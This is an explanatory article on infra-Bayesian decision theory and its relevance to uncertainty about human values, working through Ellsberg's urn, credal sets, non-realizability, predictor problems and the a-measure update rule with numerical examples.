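# Infra-Bayesian sets of distributions and uncertainty about human values

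## Human values, probability and sets of distributions

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn and make decisions when none of its hypotheses describes the world completely. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who work on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want), began publishing it in 2020. An ordinary Bayesian agent holds one probability distribution over the ways the world might be and picks the course of action with the best average result. An infra-Bayesian agent holds a set of distributions, judges each course of action by its average result under the distribution that is worst for that action, and picks the one that scores best. Kosoy and Appel designed the theory for uncertainty about an agent's environment, and whether it also suits uncertainty about what people value is less settled.

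### Acting on a guess about what someone wants

Suppose a user asks an assistant to tidy a folder of ten thousand photographs, then boards a long flight. The user might want to free up disk space, or to keep every picture and put them all in order. The assistant can delete the near-duplicates or sort everything into albums, and it has to start before the plane lands. The numbers below are ratings of how good each result would be for each kind of user.

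| | User wants space | User wants everything kept |
|---|---|---|
| Delete near-duplicates | 10 | 0 |
| Sort into albums | 4 | 8 |

Each column comes from a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the person prefers. The expected utility of an action is the average of its utilities, weighted by their probabilities. If the assistant assigns probability p to the user wanting space, deletion has an expected utility of 10p, and sorting has 4p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 4p. The two are equal at p = 4/7, or about 0.57. Deletion is better if p is higher than that, and sorting is better if it is lower.

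An agent's prior is the distribution it holds before it sees any evidence. Most agents act more than once, so they choose a policy, which is a rule that specifies the next action for every possible history of actions and observations. For example, "Sort now, and delete only if the user complains about disk space" is a policy. A policy has an expected utility, just as a single action does.

Adding the same amount to every value of a utility function, or multiplying every value by the same positive number, leaves all comparisons of expected utility unchanged. The function's zero point and unit are therefore arbitrary, as on a temperature scale. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, a master's thesis on repeated choices with uncertain rewards, uses this freedom to fit any bounded range of rewards into the interval from −1 to +1, with the formula r′ = (2r − (r_min + r_max)) / (r_max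 − r_min). The formula turns the table's 10, 8, 4 and 0 into 1, 0.6, −0.2 and −1. At p = 0.5, sorting beats deletion by 6 to 5 before rescaling and by 0.2 to 0 after it. However, rescaling only one of several functions can change a comparison that depends on them all. Doubling only the first column would put deletion ahead at p = 0.5, so comparing different functions requires a common scale, or normalisation.

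All of this takes p as given. The assistant may have no good reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.65, and the best action is different for those two values.

### Ellsberg's urn

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. An insurer faces risk because statistics show how often each outcome occurs across many similar cases. Someone judging a unique situation has no such cases to consult. "Knightian uncertainty" now means uncertainty to which an agent assigns no probabilities.

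It is not obvious that this describes anything real, since a person who has to bet will bet somehow, and an observer can try to infer probabilities from the bets. Forty years after Knight, Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* proposed a case where the attempt fails. Two urns each hold 100 balls, and every ball is red or black. One urn holds 50 of each colour. The other may hold any number of red balls from 0 to 100, and the bettor knows nothing else about the mix. A bet pays $100 if the drawn ball is the colour the bettor chose. Most people do not care which colour they bet on in either urn. Yet most would rather bet on red from the known urn than on red from the unknown one, and they have the same preference when betting on black.

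No prior fits these answers. Suppose the subject gives red a probability of q in the unknown urn and, as Kosoy assumes for simplicity, value is proportional to money. The bet on red is then worth 100q dollars and the bet on black 100(1 − q) dollars. These add up to $100 whatever q is, and so do the two bets on the known urn. But the subject values each bet on the unknown urn at less than a bet on the known urn, so the unknown urn's bets would have to add up to less than the known urn's.

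Ellsberg's evidence was an informal collection of answers from colleagues and acquaintances. Strikingly, people stood by their answers when shown the contradiction, including Leonard Savage, the statistician who had proved that anyone whose choices obey certain axioms acts as if maximising expected utility under a single distribution. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013), a survey of the later literature, calls the phenomenon ubiquitous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) is more guarded, citing experiments in which the pattern appeared less often than its reputation suggests. It also cites a rival explanation, compatible with ordinary probabilities, that people suspect whoever offers the bet of rigging the urn.

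For the design of an agent, whether Ellsberg's pattern of choices is defensible matters more than how often people choose that way. The best defence comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi, who held that refusing to name a probability can be "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence does not support one. This differs from having a probability but being unable to find it by introspection. Someone with a hidden probability would still maximise expected utility under it, and no single probability produces Ellsberg's pattern.

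If someone trustworthy looks into the unknown urn and reports that it holds at most 25 red balls, a bet on black becomes attractive. But there is still no reason to think 20 red balls more likely than 3.

### Credal sets and lower expectations

A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions that represents a belief. With two colours, the probability of red is enough to specify a distribution, so a credal set is an interval of probabilities. For the 50–50 urn, the interval is the single point 0.5. For the urn with the unknown mix, it runs from 0 to 1, and after the report that at most 25 balls are red, it runs from 0 to 0.25.

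Every distribution in the set gives a bet its own expected value, and the smallest of these is the bet's lower expectation. In symbols, if P is the set and f(ω) is the payoff in state ω, the lower expectation is

min over p in P of Σ p(ω) f(ω).

A bet that pays $100 if a ball drawn from the urn with at most 25 red balls is black has an expected value of 100(1 − q), where q is the probability of red. This is smallest at the top of the interval, q = 0.25, so the bet's lower expectation is $75. The same bet on red has an expected value of 100q, which is smallest at q = 0, so its lower expectation is $0. Under any single distribution, the expected values of the two bets add up to $100. Their lower expectations add up to $75, and the $25 difference is the length of the interval times the prize. For the urn with the unknown mix, both lower expectations are $0, so the difference is the full $100.

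The two minima come from opposite ends of the interval. A single pessimistic prior therefore cannot replace a credal set, because the worst distribution depends on the bet. Ellsberg made the same observation about subjects who lean towards the worst case. They do not expect the worst, but they act as if it were more likely than their best estimate implies. Kosoy similarly describes the imaginary opponent who picks the distribution as a mathematical way to represent aversion to the unquantifiable part of the uncertainty. An agent that follows the maximin rule chooses the policy with the highest lower expectation, and it can behave as Ellsberg's subjects did. If its interval for the unknown urn is 0.4 to 0.6, it values a bet on either colour at $40, compared with $50 for the known urn.

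A set is closed if it contains all its limit points. For example, suppose a coin's probability of heads is known only to lie strictly between 0 and 1/4. The set of possible probabilities is not closed, because it contains values arbitrarily close to 0 but not 0 itself. A bet that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails then has expected values arbitrarily close to $0, but no smallest one. Adding the endpoints 0 and 1/4 makes the set closed and gives the bet a smallest expected value of $0.

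A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. Suppose a coin's bias lies either between 0 and 1/4 or between 3/4 and 1. This set of biases is closed but not convex. If a fair coin toss decides whether to flip a coin of bias 1/4 or one of bias 3/4, the overall chance of heads is 1/2, which is in neither interval. Adding every mixture gives the full interval from 0 to 1. Mixtures also explain why the urn's interval has no gaps, although the urn can only hold a whole number of red balls, from 0 to 25. An observer who cannot rule out 10 red balls or 11, and has no view on which is likelier, has no reason to rule out a mixture of the two.

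Adding blends of the distributions already in a set doesn't change its lower expectations. Expected value changes linearly as one distribution blends into another, so a blend can't have a lower expected value than both of the original distributions. Kosoy notes that any set of distributions has the same lower expectations as its closed convex hull, the smallest closed convex set that contains it, so nothing is lost by working only with closed convex sets.

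Convexity is more contentious as a description of belief. Levi defended it by arguing that a mixture of two distributions is a possible way to resolve the conflict between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* finds this argument unclear and points out that events can be independent under both distributions but not under their mixture. If the chosen coin in the example above is flipped twice, the flips are independent whether its bias is 1/4 or 3/4. In the mixture, however, two heads have probability (1/16 + 9/16)/2 = 5/16, whereas two independent flips of a fair coin would give 1/4. This difference doesn't matter to an agent that uses only lower expectations, but it may matter under a decision rule that evaluates each distribution in the set separately.

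### From Knight to infra-Bayesianism

Knight did not think the distinction made any difference to a single decision. He thought someone who did not know the mix of balls in an urn would have to bet as though the chances were equal, but Ellsberg's subjects refused to. Ellsberg proposed judging an action by a compromise between its expected value on the best available estimate and its worst reasonable expected value. Levi developed sets of distributions into a full account of rational belief in the 1970s and 1980s, and coined the name "credal set". In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler worked out which conditions on a person's preferences amount to maximising the lower expectation over such a set. Peter Walley gathered the mathematics in his 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, whose title gave the field its current name.

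Most of this work came from philosophers, statisticians and economists. In August 2020, Diffractor (Appel's pseudonym) and Vanessa brought it to reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward by trial and error, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. They wanted to address non-realizability, the case in which the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses. They argued that this is always the case for an agent inside the world it is trying to model, because that world contains the agent and may contain things even more complex. In their theory, a hypothesis can be partial. For example, it can specify that every second bit of a sequence is 0 and leave the remaining bits under Knightian uncertainty.

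In Daniel Filan's 2022 podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy credited Gilboa and Schmeidler with an equivalent rule for updating on evidence, expressed in different mathematics. Kosoy said the new parts were the mathematical form of the rule, the link to learning guarantees, and the application to problems in which the environment predicts what the agent will do. According to the *infra-Bayesianism* entry on the mathematics wiki nLab, Kosoy and Appel's infradistributions also generalise credal sets, which themselves generalise probability distributions.

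### The world, people's values, and whose values count

The assistant with the photographs can be uncertain about what the world is like, what people value, and whose values count. These are different uncertainties, but they are easy to confuse because a set of distributions looks like a natural way to represent any of them.

Whether a backup of the folder exists is a question about the world, like the question about the urn. The assistant can find the answer, and once it has, it knows how good each result would be. The standard theory assumes that these values are known. Kosoy's thesis takes the reward as a known function of the decision and the state of the world, and Ellsberg assigned a utility of 6 to $100 and 0 to nothing.

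Whether the user wants space or completeness is a question about values, so the payoffs themselves are uncertain. Knight described a similar problem in business. A producer must predict both how much the factory will turn out and what customers will want, while the customer "does not know what he will want, and how much, and how badly". We can still calculate lower expectations. If p may be anything from 0.4 to 0.8, the lower expectation is 4 for deletion and 4.8 for sorting. But these figures are meaningful only if the table's two columns share a scale, and nobody can settle that by inspecting the user's mind the way they could count the balls in an urn.

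Finally, suppose the user shares the folder with a brother. The user wants to free up space, the brother wants to keep everything, and both have said so plainly. The assistant has all the relevant facts about both of them but still does not know what to do. The number p is now the weight given to one sibling's wishes against the other's, instead of a probability. An interval for p is now the range of weights those wishes might deserve, and observing the siblings more closely will not by itself narrow it.

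## Why a single prior can fail when the truth lies outside the hypotheses

The assistant with the photographs considered only two kinds of user. If the real user wants something else, perhaps just the pictures of one relative, no evidence can lead the assistant to that conclusion, because under Bayes' rule a hypothesis that starts with zero probability stays at zero. Hypotheses about the world can leave out the truth in the same way. This problem is called non-realizability, and according to Kosoy and Appel, every agent inside the world it models must face it.

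### Why the truth is missing

An agent with limited computing power has to make predictions from its hypotheses and find good policies for them. Kosoy's overview of the research programme, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), points out that this is feasible only if the agent can find a good policy for each hypothesis, which usually requires being able to simulate each one. Every hypothesis is then simpler than the agent, which has to work with all of them.

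The world includes the agent, as well as people and machines at least as complicated as the agent, and an exact description would have to cover them all. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) makes the agent's place in the world precise by modelling the environment as a computation that runs the agent as one of its parts. An agent can't specify a hypothesis more computationally complex than itself, which Gelb (2025) calls "irreflexivity" in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*. In an interview on Filan's podcast AXRP, Kosoy described another obstacle to an exact description, one that doesn't depend on size. An agent that learned a prediction of its own next action could do the opposite.

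If this is right, no real agent's prior includes the true environment. A prior has a "grain of truth" if it gives the true hypothesis nonzero probability.

The phrase "grain of truth" comes from game theory, as does the most serious challenge to this argument. Suppose two players face each other repeatedly and each tries to learn the other's strategy. If each predicts by simulating the other, the simulations never end. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed the problem of finding a reasonably large class of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who hold beliefs over that class. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues construct such a class, which contains every computable strategy. Their players consult a "reflective oracle", a hypothetical device that gives mutually consistent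 answers to questions about programs, including programs that consult it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) takes a similar approach for agents that are part of the universe they predict.

Wyeth and colleagues call their result a general solution, but *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) still lists the problem as open. Kosoy objects that many different reflective oracles exist and all the players must use the same one, as though somebody had coordinated their designs in advance. The strategies are also only limit-computable, so a program can approach the right answer but can't determine how close it is. The construction shows that an agent's hypotheses can in principle include agents like itself, but it doesn't help an agent that has a fixed computing budget and meets unfamiliar agents.

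### What a misspecified prior still gets right

A Bayesian agent's prior has a grain of truth if it gives the true environment a nonzero probability. In that case, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins's merging of opinions theorem implies that the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities as long as it keeps following the same policy, though it may stay wrong about what would have happened under other policies. Without a grain of truth, the theorem doesn't apply, and the results range from tolerable to bad.

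Gelb illustrates both with a forecaster who watches a coin being flipped. The forecaster assumes that the flips are independent, that the coin has a fixed but unknown bias, and that every bias is equally likely. These assumptions lead to Laplace's rule of succession: after h heads in N flips, the probability of heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/(N + 2). If the assumptions are true, this probability converges to the coin's bias as N grows.

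Now suppose the flips strictly alternate between heads and tails. No coin in the forecaster's class behaves like this. The forecast converges to 1/2, which misses the pattern but gets the long-run frequency right, and no other fixed bias would approximate the sequence better.

Suppose instead that the flips come in runs of doubling length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on.

| Run just finished | Heads so far | Flips so far | Forecast of heads | Next run |
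|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 heads | 5 | 7 | 6/9 ≈ 0.67 | 8 tails |
| 8 tails | 5 | 15 | 6/17 ≈ 0.35 | 16 heads |
| 16 heads | 21 | 31 | 22/33 ≈ 0.67 | 32 tails |
| 32 tails | 21 | 63 | 22/65 ≈ 0.34 | 64 heads |

At the end of each run, the forecaster gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that is about to stop coming up. It favours heads for the first 11 of the 32 tails, then favours tails for the first 21 of the 64 heads. These mistakes take up about a third of every run, and because each run is twice as long as the one before, the mistakes also last twice as long each time.

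Someone who always bet on the side the forecaster favoured would still win about two-thirds of these flips, compared with at most half of the alternating ones. The forecasts are harmful when a lot depends on them at a turning point. After the 16 heads, for example, the forecaster expects about 21 heads in the next 32 flips and gets none.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, explains what a prior still guarantees when the truth lies outside its hypotheses. A forecaster's score here is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so lower is better. If a prior gives some hypothesis a weight of 1/1000, it gives any sequence of events at least 1/1000 of the probability that the hypothesis does. The total score of a forecaster using that prior can therefore never be worse than the hypothesis's by more than log 1000, about 7, however long the sequence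 and whether or not the truth is among the hypotheses. But the posterior can oscillate forever, as it does with the doubling runs, probabilities can be badly calibrated, and the agent can get causes wrong.

Good predictions on average also don't guarantee good actions. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes an agent whose hypotheses all treat observations as independent draws, and who can choose between two actions, one always worse than the other. The agent takes the worse action as long as the observations strictly alternate, and switches permanently to the better one when the pattern first breaks. Under every hypothesis, a long alternation is extremely unlikely, so this policy scores almost perfectly. But if the observations alternate forever, the agent always takes the worse action. Nobody would design this policy on purpose, but a guarantee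 that covers only the agent's own hypotheses doesn't rule it out.

In the standard case of a wrong model, the data come from a stable distribution that the model doesn't contain. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reviews results showing that the posterior then settles on the closest member of the model, but its intervals no longer have their usual coverage, and collecting more data generally doesn't help. One repair is to raise the likelihood to a power w below 1, which makes the posterior less confident. This does little for the doubling runs, where Laplace's rule becomes (wh + 1)/(wN + 2) and still swings between 1/3 and 2/3 in the long run.

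Kosoy accepts that Bayesian guarantees sometimes still hold if the environment is ergodic, which roughly means that it settles into a stable long-run distribution. But Kosoy doesn't think the real world does this. A well-chosen prior can also do better than Laplace's. The Solomonoff prior covers all computable sequences and favours simple ones. In 2011 Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved that it learns to predict every second bit of a sequence if those bits are always the same, even if the bits in between follow no computable rule. They left open the case where the predictable bits are random with a fixed bias. The prior is uncomputable, so a real agent could only approximate it.

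### Betting against Omega

A single prior does much worse when something in the environment can predict the agent. In another of Gelb's examples, there are two yes-no questions, A and B, and all four combinations of answers are equally likely. A predictor called Omega chooses one question to ask, and the agent can bet on yes, bet on no, or refuse. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Omega knows the answers and can predict how the agent would bet on each question.

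Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his bet has no influence on the answer. Whichever question he hears, he must give either yes or no a probability of at least 1/2. Betting on the likelier answer then seems to be worth at least 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.05, so he bets. But the answers he would give to A and B are both correct only a quarter of the time. In every other case Omega asks him a question he will get wrong. His real expected payoff is

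1/4 × 1.10 − 3/4 × 1 = −$0.475.

Bob keeps betting after he loses because, however he changes his probabilities, one of the two answers will still seem at least 50% likely. He would stop only if he believed that the correct answer depends on his bet.

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a credal set. Its members all make the four combinations of answers equally likely, but they include every possible rule for choosing the question. If she plans to answer yes to everything, this is the worst rule for her:

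| True answers | Question asked | Result of betting yes |
|---|---|---|
| A yes, B yes | A | +$1.10 |
| A yes, B no | B | −$1 |
| A no, B yes | A | −$1 |
| A no, B no | A | −$1 |

The lower expectation of this plan is −$0.475, and a similar rule gives the same result for any other plan that bets on both questions. Betting only on A is slightly worse, with an expected payoff of −$0.50, because Omega could ask A only when her answer would be wrong, which is half the time. Refusing is worth $0 under every distribution in the set, so Ingrid refuses. She needs no theory of how Omega predicts her, because the maximin rule evaluates each plan under the worst distribution for that plan.

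On AXRP, Filan asked why an agent couldn't average over the convex set and remain an ordinary Bayesian. Kosoy answered that an average is a single distribution, so it makes definite predictions about the things the agent wanted to leave open. If Ingrid averaged her set, she would reason as Bob does. Kosoy describes the ordinary agent's certainty that the world is computationally simple as a "dogmatic belief".

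If Omega chose questions at random, Ingrid's caution would cost her $0.05 a round. The example assumes that Omega can foresee every bet. A player who answered by tossing a coin that Omega couldn't predict would be right half the time and make $0.05 a round, so the maximin rule would recommend tossing the coin. Infra-Bayesian theory usually treats a random number generator as part of the environment, where Omega may be able to read it.

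*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) describes a similar problem from philosophy, the "adversarial offer" of Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer. A buyer may pay $1 for one of two boxes. The seller has put $3 in each box that the buyer was predicted not to choose. A buyer who thinks the contents are already fixed must believe that at least one box has a 50% chance of holding the $3, which makes it worth $1.50. But if the prediction is right, the box the buyer chooses is empty. The article leaves open whether such a situation could arise. If it couldn't, these examples would be weaker evidence against the single prior, though the argument from limited computing power would be unaffected.

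### Does learning require simulating the truth?

A commenter on Gelb's article questioned irreflexivity with an example in which an unknown function assigns a number to every network of points and links. One hypothesis is that the number is the size of the largest group of points that are all linked to each other. The other is that it is the size of the largest group with no links between its points. Nobody knows an efficient way to calculate either number for large networks, so a practical learner can't simulate either hypothesis. But it can find out which is true by asking for the function's value on a single network of ten points that are all linked, where the first hypothesis gives 10 and the second gives 1. The commenter concluded that the difficulty of learning depends on the class of hypotheses as a whole, not on how hard each one is to compute.

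Kosoy agreed but thought the point mostly irrelevant. Outside contrived examples, a class that is feasible to learn rarely contains hypotheses that are infeasible to evaluate. Avoiding non-realizability would require a class that designers could write down in practice, that an agent could feasibly learn, and that included an exact description of the universe. Kosoy finds this extremely implausible, because designers know too little about the world to build in such a description, so they must use a very broad class.

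This is a plausibility judgement that no theorem supports. It also makes the argument rely on the designers' ignorance as well as the agent's size. But the network example shows less than it might seem to, because a learner that has identified the right function still can't calculate its value for a large new network, and an agent usually needs its hypotheses for that kind of prediction.

### Agnostic learning

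The usual response to non-realizability is to stop trying to find the truth and to aim for the best result available from a fixed list. An agnostic learner has a class of policies Π and assumes nothing about the environment. It succeeds if the policy it ends up with, π̂, satisfies

V(π̂) ≥ max over π in Π of V(π) − ε,

where V is a policy's expected reward in the actual environment and ε is a small tolerance.

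Agnostic learning works well in supervised learning, where the learner sees labelled examples and has to label new ones. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023) describe the theory for this setting as complete in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*. Agnostic learning is possible exactly when the class of rules has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. The learner then picks the rule with the fewest errors on the examples, although Kosoy and Pathak note that finding this rule can take an impractical amount of computation.

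One labelled photograph tests every rule in the class, because it shows which of them would have been right. But an agent that acts over many steps sees only the consequences of its own actions, so each attempt reveals little about policies that would have acted differently. With A actions available at each of H steps, there are A^H possible sequences of actions, which is more than 10^15 for two actions and 50 steps. For the hardest classes, the number of attempts needed is at least proportional to 1/ε² times the smallest of A^H, the number of policies, and the number of states times the number of actions.

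Some classes of policies are much easier. Jia and colleagues consider policies that take action 1 in one particular state and action 0 everywhere else. For these, the number of attempts needed grows only polynomially with the number of steps, however many states there are. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the general problem remains intractable even if the learner can return to any state it has already visited, or can instead start from a distribution that covers the states well. They also find an efficient method for learners that can do both, in environments where each observation reveals which of a limited number of hidden states the agent is in.

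*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis, notes that realizability, the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses, can be hard to verify in practice. Jia and colleagues warn that even mild misspecification can invalidate guarantees that depend on this assumption.

Kosoy and Pathak propose a middle course that still assumes one of the hypotheses is true, but uses partial hypotheses and lets an adversary choose whatever these leave open. The learner has to do nearly as well as an agent that knew the true hypothesis from the start but not the adversary's choices. This is much less demanding than requiring an exact description of the world, but the hypotheses still have to describe enough of it to be useful. According to *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, that would probably still require a very broad class of very detailed hypotheses.

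## Infra-Bayesian beliefs and how they are updated

A partial hypothesis, such as "every second bit is 0", leaves some of the world's behaviour unspecified. In infra-Bayesian theory, such a hypothesis is called a law. A law assigns each policy a credal set, which contains every distribution over histories of actions and observations that the hypothesis allows if the agent follows that policy. Ingrid's belief about Omega was a law because it gave each of her betting plans its own set of distributions.

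Infra-Bayesianism uses laws as hypotheses instead of the more obvious choice, sets of environments, because two different sets can be impossible to tell apart. Suppose an agent either presses a button or doesn't, and then sees a light. In one environment the light is always red, in another it is always green, and in a third it is red if the agent presses the button and green otherwise. An agent that presses the button can't distinguish the third environment from the first, and one that doesn't press it can't distinguish the third from the second. Adding the third environment to a set that already contains the other two therefore doesn't change what either policy could lead to. A law records only what each policy could lead to, so both sets give the same law.

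### A prior over laws

An infra-Bayesian agent usually considers many laws and has an ordinary prior over them. Its uncertainty therefore has two layers. It averages across laws, using their probabilities, but within each law it has Knightian uncertainty and takes the minimum. If law i has prior probability w_i and assigns policy π the credal set C_i(π), the value of the policy is

Σ w_i × (min over p in C_i(π) of E_p[U]),

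where U is the utility of the whole history.

The witness looked into Ellsberg's unknown urn and reported that at most 25 of its 100 balls are red. Suppose a bettor is 90% confident that the witness is reliable, and thinks that otherwise the urn could hold any mix. The bettor can bet $100 on a colour or take a guaranteed $20.

| | Witness reliable | Witness unreliable | Probabilistic mixture (90–10) | Knightian mixture |
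|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on black | $75 | $0 | $67.50 | $0 |
| Bet on red | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Take the money | $20 | $20 | $20 | $20 |

To form the probabilistic mixture, the bettor takes every possible pair of distributions, one from each credal set, and averages each pair with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The probability of red can then be anything from 0 to 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.325, which gives black its value of $67.50. A Knightian mixture is the unweighted union of the sets, plus any blends of their distributions needed to make it convex. Here the union is the full interval from 0 to 1, so the bettor acts as if there were no report and takes the $20. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) builds its agent's beliefs by nesting these two operations.

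The choice of mixture determines how much a very pessimistic hypothesis can affect the agent. If the witness is unreliable, both bets have a lower expectation of $0. In the probabilistic mixture, this possibility makes black less valuable but can't make red look better than black. More generally, a law that gives every policy the same value doesn't affect the choice in such a mixture, however low that value is. An agent that assigns a small probability to "I am doomed whatever I do" chooses its policy based on the other laws. In a Knightian mixture, the same hypothesis would make all policies look equally bad.

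Kosoy argues that a law can be true without describing the world completely, so an agent can reasonably assign probabilities to laws even if all of them are incomplete. A designer could start with a prior that favours simple hypotheses but requires far too much computation to use, then replace each hypothesis with a law that keeps only its tractable parts. If even these probabilities seem unjustified, the agent can have a credal set of priors over laws.

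### When evidence arrives

Evidence causes a difficulty within a single law. Suppose a credal set consists of two distributions, P and Q, and their mixtures. The agent might see a certain piece of evidence, and if it does, it must choose between actions x and y.

| | Under P | Under Q |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the evidence | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Value if the evidence does not appear | 0.8 | 0.8 |
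| Value of x after the evidence | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Value of y after the evidence | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Before anything happens, a plan to choose x has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.85 under P and 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.793 under Q. Its lower expectation is 0.793. A plan to choose y has an expected value of 0.65 under P and 0.797 under Q, so its lower expectation is 0.65. The plan to choose x is therefore the maximin choice.

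Suppose the evidence appears and the agent updates in the obvious way, by applying Bayes' rule to P and Q separately. Action x is then worth 0.9 under one distribution and 0.1 under the other, while y is worth 0.5 under both, so the agent switches to y. It abandons its plan even though it knew from the start that this evidence might appear. This update also discards the fact that P gave the evidence fifty times the probability that Q did.

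Leaving the distributions unnormalised would preserve that difference. If each value is multiplied by the probability of the evidence, x is worth 0.45 under P and 0.001 under Q, while y is worth 0.25 under P and 0.005 under Q. But this gives Q more influence, because the evidence is so unlikely under Q that both minima now come from it. The agent still picks y. The calculation leaves out the value of the branch in which the evidence doesn't appear, and under Q nearly all the value of either plan came from that branch.

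An a-measure includes both. It is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ scales it to give an unnormalised distribution, and b is a constant equal to the value from branches already ruled out. Its value for a payoff function f is λE_μ[f] + b. An ordinary distribution is an a-measure with λ = 1 and b = 0. The infra-Bayesian update keeps the part of λμ that is consistent with the evidence and adds the expected value of the excluded part to b. After the update, P has a total measure of 0.5 and b = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, while Q has a total measure of 0.01 and b = 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792.

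| | Under P | Under Q | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.45 + 0.4 = 0.85 | 0.001 + 0.792 = 0.793 | 0.793 |
| y | 0.25 + 0.4 = 0.65 | 0.005 + 0.792 = 0.797 | 0.65 |

The agent picks x, as planned. The sums are the same as before the evidence, but split into a part that is already determined and a part that is not yet determined, so the two calculations must give the same answer.

The last step is to renormalise. Under a probability distribution, a payoff that is always 0 has an expected value of 0, and one that is always 1 has an expected value of 1. After the update above, the corresponding lower expectations are 0.4 and 0.802. Subtracting 0.4 from both constants and then dividing everything by 0.802 − 0.4 = 0.402 restores these lower expectations to 0 and 1. Action x then scores 0.978 and y scores 0.622, so their order is unchanged.

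The divisor 0.402 plays the same role as the probability of the evidence in Bayes' rule. It is the difference between the lower expectation if the best possible outcome follows the evidence and the lower expectation if the worst does. If the agent has a prior over several laws, it multiplies each law's weight by that law's version of this number, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. A law gets zero weight if nothing that happens after the evidence can change its lower expectation.

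For a single distribution, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule. Subtracting the constant removes the excluded branch entirely, and the divisor is the probability of the evidence. Aryal and colleagues checked this by giving their agent a single a-measure in four simple gambling problems, where its results exactly matched those of a Bayesian agent.

### Infradistributions

After renormalising, P has a measure with a total of about 1.24 and a constant of 0, while Q has a measure with a total of about 0.025 and a constant of about 0.975. The updated belief is therefore no longer a credal set, and the theory needs a broader kind of belief, called an infradistribution. This is a closed, convex set of a-measures whose lower expectations are 0 for a payoff that is always 0 and 1 for a payoff that is always 1. It must also meet some more technical conditions. One of these requires the set to include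 everything that could be added without changing any lower expectation, so two infradistributions that give the same evaluations are the same set. Credal sets correspond to crisp infradistributions, in which the a-measures that determine the minimum all have a total of 1 and a constant of 0.

An infradistribution can also be described without sets, as a function that takes a payoff function and returns its lower expectation. This function is linear for an ordinary distribution, so the value of a half-and-half blend of two bets is the average of their values. It only has to be concave for an infradistribution, so the blend can be worth more than the average but never less. For example, a bet on red and a bet on black from the unknown urn are each worth $0, but half of each guarantees $50. Kosoy and Appel proved that the set and function descriptions are equivalent. Many ideas from probability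 theory carry over because the only essential difference is that the function may be concave rather than linear.

The set of a-measures is usually infinite, but an agent may not have to store all of it, because only the corners are needed to find a minimum. Aryal and colleagues point out that the update maps straight lines to straight lines, so it never creates new corners. The example therefore needed calculations only for P and Q, not for their mixtures. Aryal and colleagues' program handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and a small number of hypotheses.

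A credal set can be read as the claim that the true distribution is one of its members. It's less clear what a general infradistribution means as a belief, because it can include a measure with a total of 1.24, which can't be the true distribution because probabilities must total 1. Kosoy suggests reading an infradistribution as a promise about expected utility whose strength depends on the true distribution. On this reading, a credal set is a promise of a fixed minimum if the true distribution is in the set, and of nothing if it isn't.

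### Dynamic consistency

Kosoy and Appel designed the update to be dynamically consistent. This means that if two policies differ only in what they do after a certain history, and the agent prefers one continuation after updating on that history, it must also have preferred the policy containing that continuation from the start.

Economists had long known that conditioning each member of a set lacks this property. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) illustrates the problem with another of Ellsberg's urns. The urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow. The bettor's credal set allows anything from 30 to 50 red balls. The bettor will learn whether the drawn ball is yellow and, if it isn't, will choose whether to bet $100 on black or on red. In one version of the game a yellow ball pays nothing, and in the other it pays $100.

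| | Yellow pays $0 | Yellow pays $100 | After "not yellow", conditioning each member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose black | $33.33 | $58.33 | $44.44 |
| Choose red | $25 | $66.67 | $42.86 |

The best plan is to choose black if yellow pays nothing and red if yellow pays. But conditioning leads to black in both versions, because the two games look identical once yellow is ruled out. The infra-Bayesian update leads to the planned choice in each version, because the constant b accounts for what yellow would have paid.

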